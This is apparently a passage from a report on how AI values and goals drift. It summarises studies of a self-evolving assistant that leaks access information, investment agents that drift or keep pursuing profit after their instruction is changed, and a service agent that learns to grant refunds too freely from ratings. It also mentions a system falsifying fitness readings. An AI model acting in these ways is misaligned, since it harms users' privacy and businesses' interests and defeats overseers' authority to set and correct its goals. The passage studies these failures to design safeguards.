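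*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) studied subtler failures in a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant could revise its operating rules, memory procedures or tools. In one illustration, it adopted a rule after receiving feedback on a task. The rule was useful for that task but later caused the assistant to disclose access information that nobody needed. A copy that had not evolved kept the information private.

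The benchmark has 48 task sequences, each with five chances to evolve and five safety tests. Self-evolving assistants usually completed more of the test tasks than their unchanged counterparts, but they also had safety failures that the counterparts did not. This difference can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, because Das and colleagues revised the tasks to find cases where the evolved assistant failed and the unchanged one remained safe. Their results do show that harmless requests can lead to such failures in three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna.

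### Drift under a fixed instruction

An agent's behaviour can also drift from its goal when the agent is not improving itself. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each had written instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. The models then received emails and news stories pressuring them towards the opposite goal, but none of these messages ordered them to switch.

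The drift score compares investments with and without this pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2. After 30 simulated quarters, agents told simply to maximize profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful instruction significantly reduced drift in every case.

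In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profits for a while and then return to cutting emissions. Longer periods of chasing profits led to more drift afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but when it was under pressure after the longest period, it failed to sell many of the stocks it already held.

Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length, drift mostly fell. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, the agents increasingly failed to return to useful work. They consider this evidence only suggestive, because most correlations were not statistically significant.

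In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that under the original pressure, almost no drift occurred over 30 quarters in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then asked the newer models to take over from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

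These agents were not self-improving, so neither paper shows that self-improvement causes goal drift. But a self-improving system also passes records of its work to later versions. The transcript experiment suggests that a successor could pick up an earlier version's drift from those records, even if the written goal stayed the same and the successor would have followed it without them.

### Human approval

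If a score leaves out what people care about, the obvious remedy is to ask them whether they approve. Their approval is a standard outside the system, but the system's behaviour affects it.

Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds, with simulated customers who rated its work. Every ten rounds, they tested its conduct on ten requests. It behaved well until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before that, it had refunded a customer who made an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It came to associate refunds with good ratings and began to offer them too freely.

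This was a single simulation, but it shows that approval can mislead an agent without any deception. The customer really was pleased, but the rating left out the shop's interests.

People usually discover that their approval was mistaken by looking at what happened afterwards. The shop would see the cost of the refunds in its accounts. A patient who liked a reassuring doctor may change their mind when the illness gets worse. This supports Silver and Sutton's preference for judging results rather than proposals. But judging results fails if the system also controls what people learn about them, as in the plan to falsify the fitness readings, where the user is pleased both before and after. Approval therefore works as an anchor only when people have information that does not pass through the system. People who have had no dealings with the system can provide a further check, since it has had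 no opportunity to win them over.

### A written constitution

A constitution here is a document that describes how an AI system should behave. The system cannot influence the document through charm or deception, as it might a human evaluator, and outsiders can compare the system's conduct with the text.

Anthropic introduced a training method based on such a document in 2022. A model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers. It also uses them to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices provide a reward for further training. People write the principles, but a model decides how they apply to each case.

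In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which it expects to keep revising. Anthropic decides what the document contains, and Claude models comment on it and help produce training material based on it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's agreement with the document is not strong evidence that it is right, because training on the document shaped that agreement. This is the self-endorsement problem again, since training on almost any constitution could produce a model that approves of it.

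A model's interpretation of a text can change even if the text doesn't. One version might read "avoid serious harm" as covering financial loss, and a later version might not. Several agents in the investment experiments also drifted from a written goal that stayed the same. To detect changes in interpretation, people could test every new version on a collection of cases with agreed rulings.

The system must also be unable to change the text. In *SEABench*, the assistant could revise files that included its own policies. A constitution stored in such a file would be another standard the system could rewrite.

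Reading a constitution faithfully cannot reveal that it is wrong. Suppose it requires a system always to keep users' secrets, and a user confides a plan to poison someone. Under this rule, the system must keep the plan secret, which nearly everyone would reject. People see that the rule is wrong by judging the case themselves, so a constitution is better understood as a record of values than as their source. People can use it to hold a system to what they have already decided, but they need some other way to decide whether to change it.

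### Idealised reflection

The philosopher John Rawls described such a method, which he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with confident judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever seems less secure, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together. The poisoning case might lead someone to add an exception to the rule about secrets. In another case, they might keep the principle and give up a prejudice.

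A person can discover that an apparent reflective equilibrium was mistaken by judging a new case or by considering a new argument or fact. But the method is a form of coherentism, so two people who start with different judgments may each reach an equilibrium and still disagree.

This matters more if an AI system does the reflecting. A system that starts from its own judgments and revises them by its own sense of what is plausible ends up with an ungrounded standard, however carefully it reasons. If it has to account for judgments that people supplied and that it cannot alter, those judgments act as an anchor. The system could still propose that some are mistaken, but people would have to agree.

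Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", takes idealisation further. Roughly, an AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Unlike an anchor made only of current opinions, this would allow for present values being wrong.

It also removes one incentive to manipulate people. The standard refers to what they would want under better conditions, so persuading them to want something else now does not change it. In the previous section's envelope example, an agent likewise gains nothing by writing its own message.

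Nobody can observe what these idealised people would want. If a system concludes that humanity would, on reflection, welcome something that nearly everyone now finds horrifying, the conclusion might be a discovery or a mistake. As a partial test, a system could predict how people's opinions will change after they learn certain facts or hear the best arguments on each side, and researchers could compare the prediction with what a group actually concludes. Accurate predictions would give some reason to trust the system about small amounts of reflection, but much less reason to trust it about minds very different from any that exist.

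The result may also depend on how the extrapolation is done. A person who learned history before psychology might reach a different view than if they had learned psychology first. Someone would have to decide which route counts, and they could not use the extrapolation to decide without already having chosen a method.

### Could a standard for values be grounded at all?

Whether values can be grounded depends partly on what they are. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, cruelty could be wrong even if every person and machine approved of it. An evaluation standard could then be checked against moral facts, and a capable enough system might discover moral truths that people have missed, as it might discover theorems.

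But even if moral facts exist, people would still need a way to check claims about them. Two realists who disagree about eating meat have no equivalent of a proof checker, which can reject a bad proof. Some realists identify moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about what makes lives go well, and these can be partly studied. Others rely on moral intuition and argument. They can reply that mathematics also rests on axioms that no instrument confirms, and that careful people have nevertheless come to agree on a great deal. In either case, a system that claimed to have found a new moral truth would have to persuade people by a method they already had reason to trust. Moral knowledge would also not be enough, because an agent could know what was right and have no motive to do it.

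Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this independent kind. Many think that moral judgments express attitudes, or that people construct moral standards. Standards for values can still be grounded on these views, because what patients prefer, or what a community would agree to after discussion, is outside the AI system even if it depends on people.

On an anti-realist view, an AI system can be wrong about human values, but it is less clear what it would mean for humanity as a whole to be wrong. Many anti-realists answer that people can be wrong by their own standards, for example when their attitudes rest on false beliefs or would not survive reflection. This kind of standard is also easier to corrupt than a realist one, because a system that changed everyone's attitudes might change what a simple anti-realist standard measures, but would not change the moral facts that realists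 posit.

In practice, moral realism and anti-realism recommend much the same precautions. A realist needs human judgment as evidence about moral facts, and an anti-realist needs it because it helps determine the standard, so both have reason to stop a system from manipulating that judgment. They differ most over a system that reports, after long reflection, that humanity's deepest values are mistaken. A realist has to take seriously that the system may be right, whereas an anti-realist may answer that values nobody could come to share have no authority over anyone.

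### Telling moral progress from drift

If human values should be able to change, distance from the original values cannot be the test of drift. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profits for 15 quarters, then replaced the written instruction with one to minimize emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. These agents had not drifted at all from their first instruction, even though they completely failed to follow their current one.

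In that case the answer depends on authority, since the researchers were entitled to change the goal and the agents had no right to keep it. Pu and colleagues likewise hold that a change to a system's behavioural requirements needs authorization and an evaluation of its effects on safety and the people concerned. But approval does not show that a change is right, because the people in charge can also be mistaken.

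Approval by an earlier or later version of the system is no better as a test. Many people in the eighteenth century thought slavery acceptable and would have rejected the values that replaced theirs, so requiring their consent would have blocked one of the clearest cases of moral progress. Later approval is too easy to get, because a system whose values have drifted approves of the values it ended up with.

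How the change came about is better evidence. Opponents of slavery drew on the testimony of enslaved people, who could describe what was being done to them and whose suffering did not depend on anyone's theory. The service agent began to favour refunds because of a high rating, which the customer would have given whether or not the refund was fair. A general test is whether the same cause would have produced the change even if the new value had been a mistake. If so, the change gives no reason to think the new value is better. Realists and anti-realists will understand "mistake" differently, but both can use the test.

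The test requires knowing why a system's values changed, and the reasons for such changes are often unclear even in people. Until researchers can reliably determine those reasons, a cautious designer would keep the earlier version and the power to restore it, and would let people outside the loop hear from those the new values affect.
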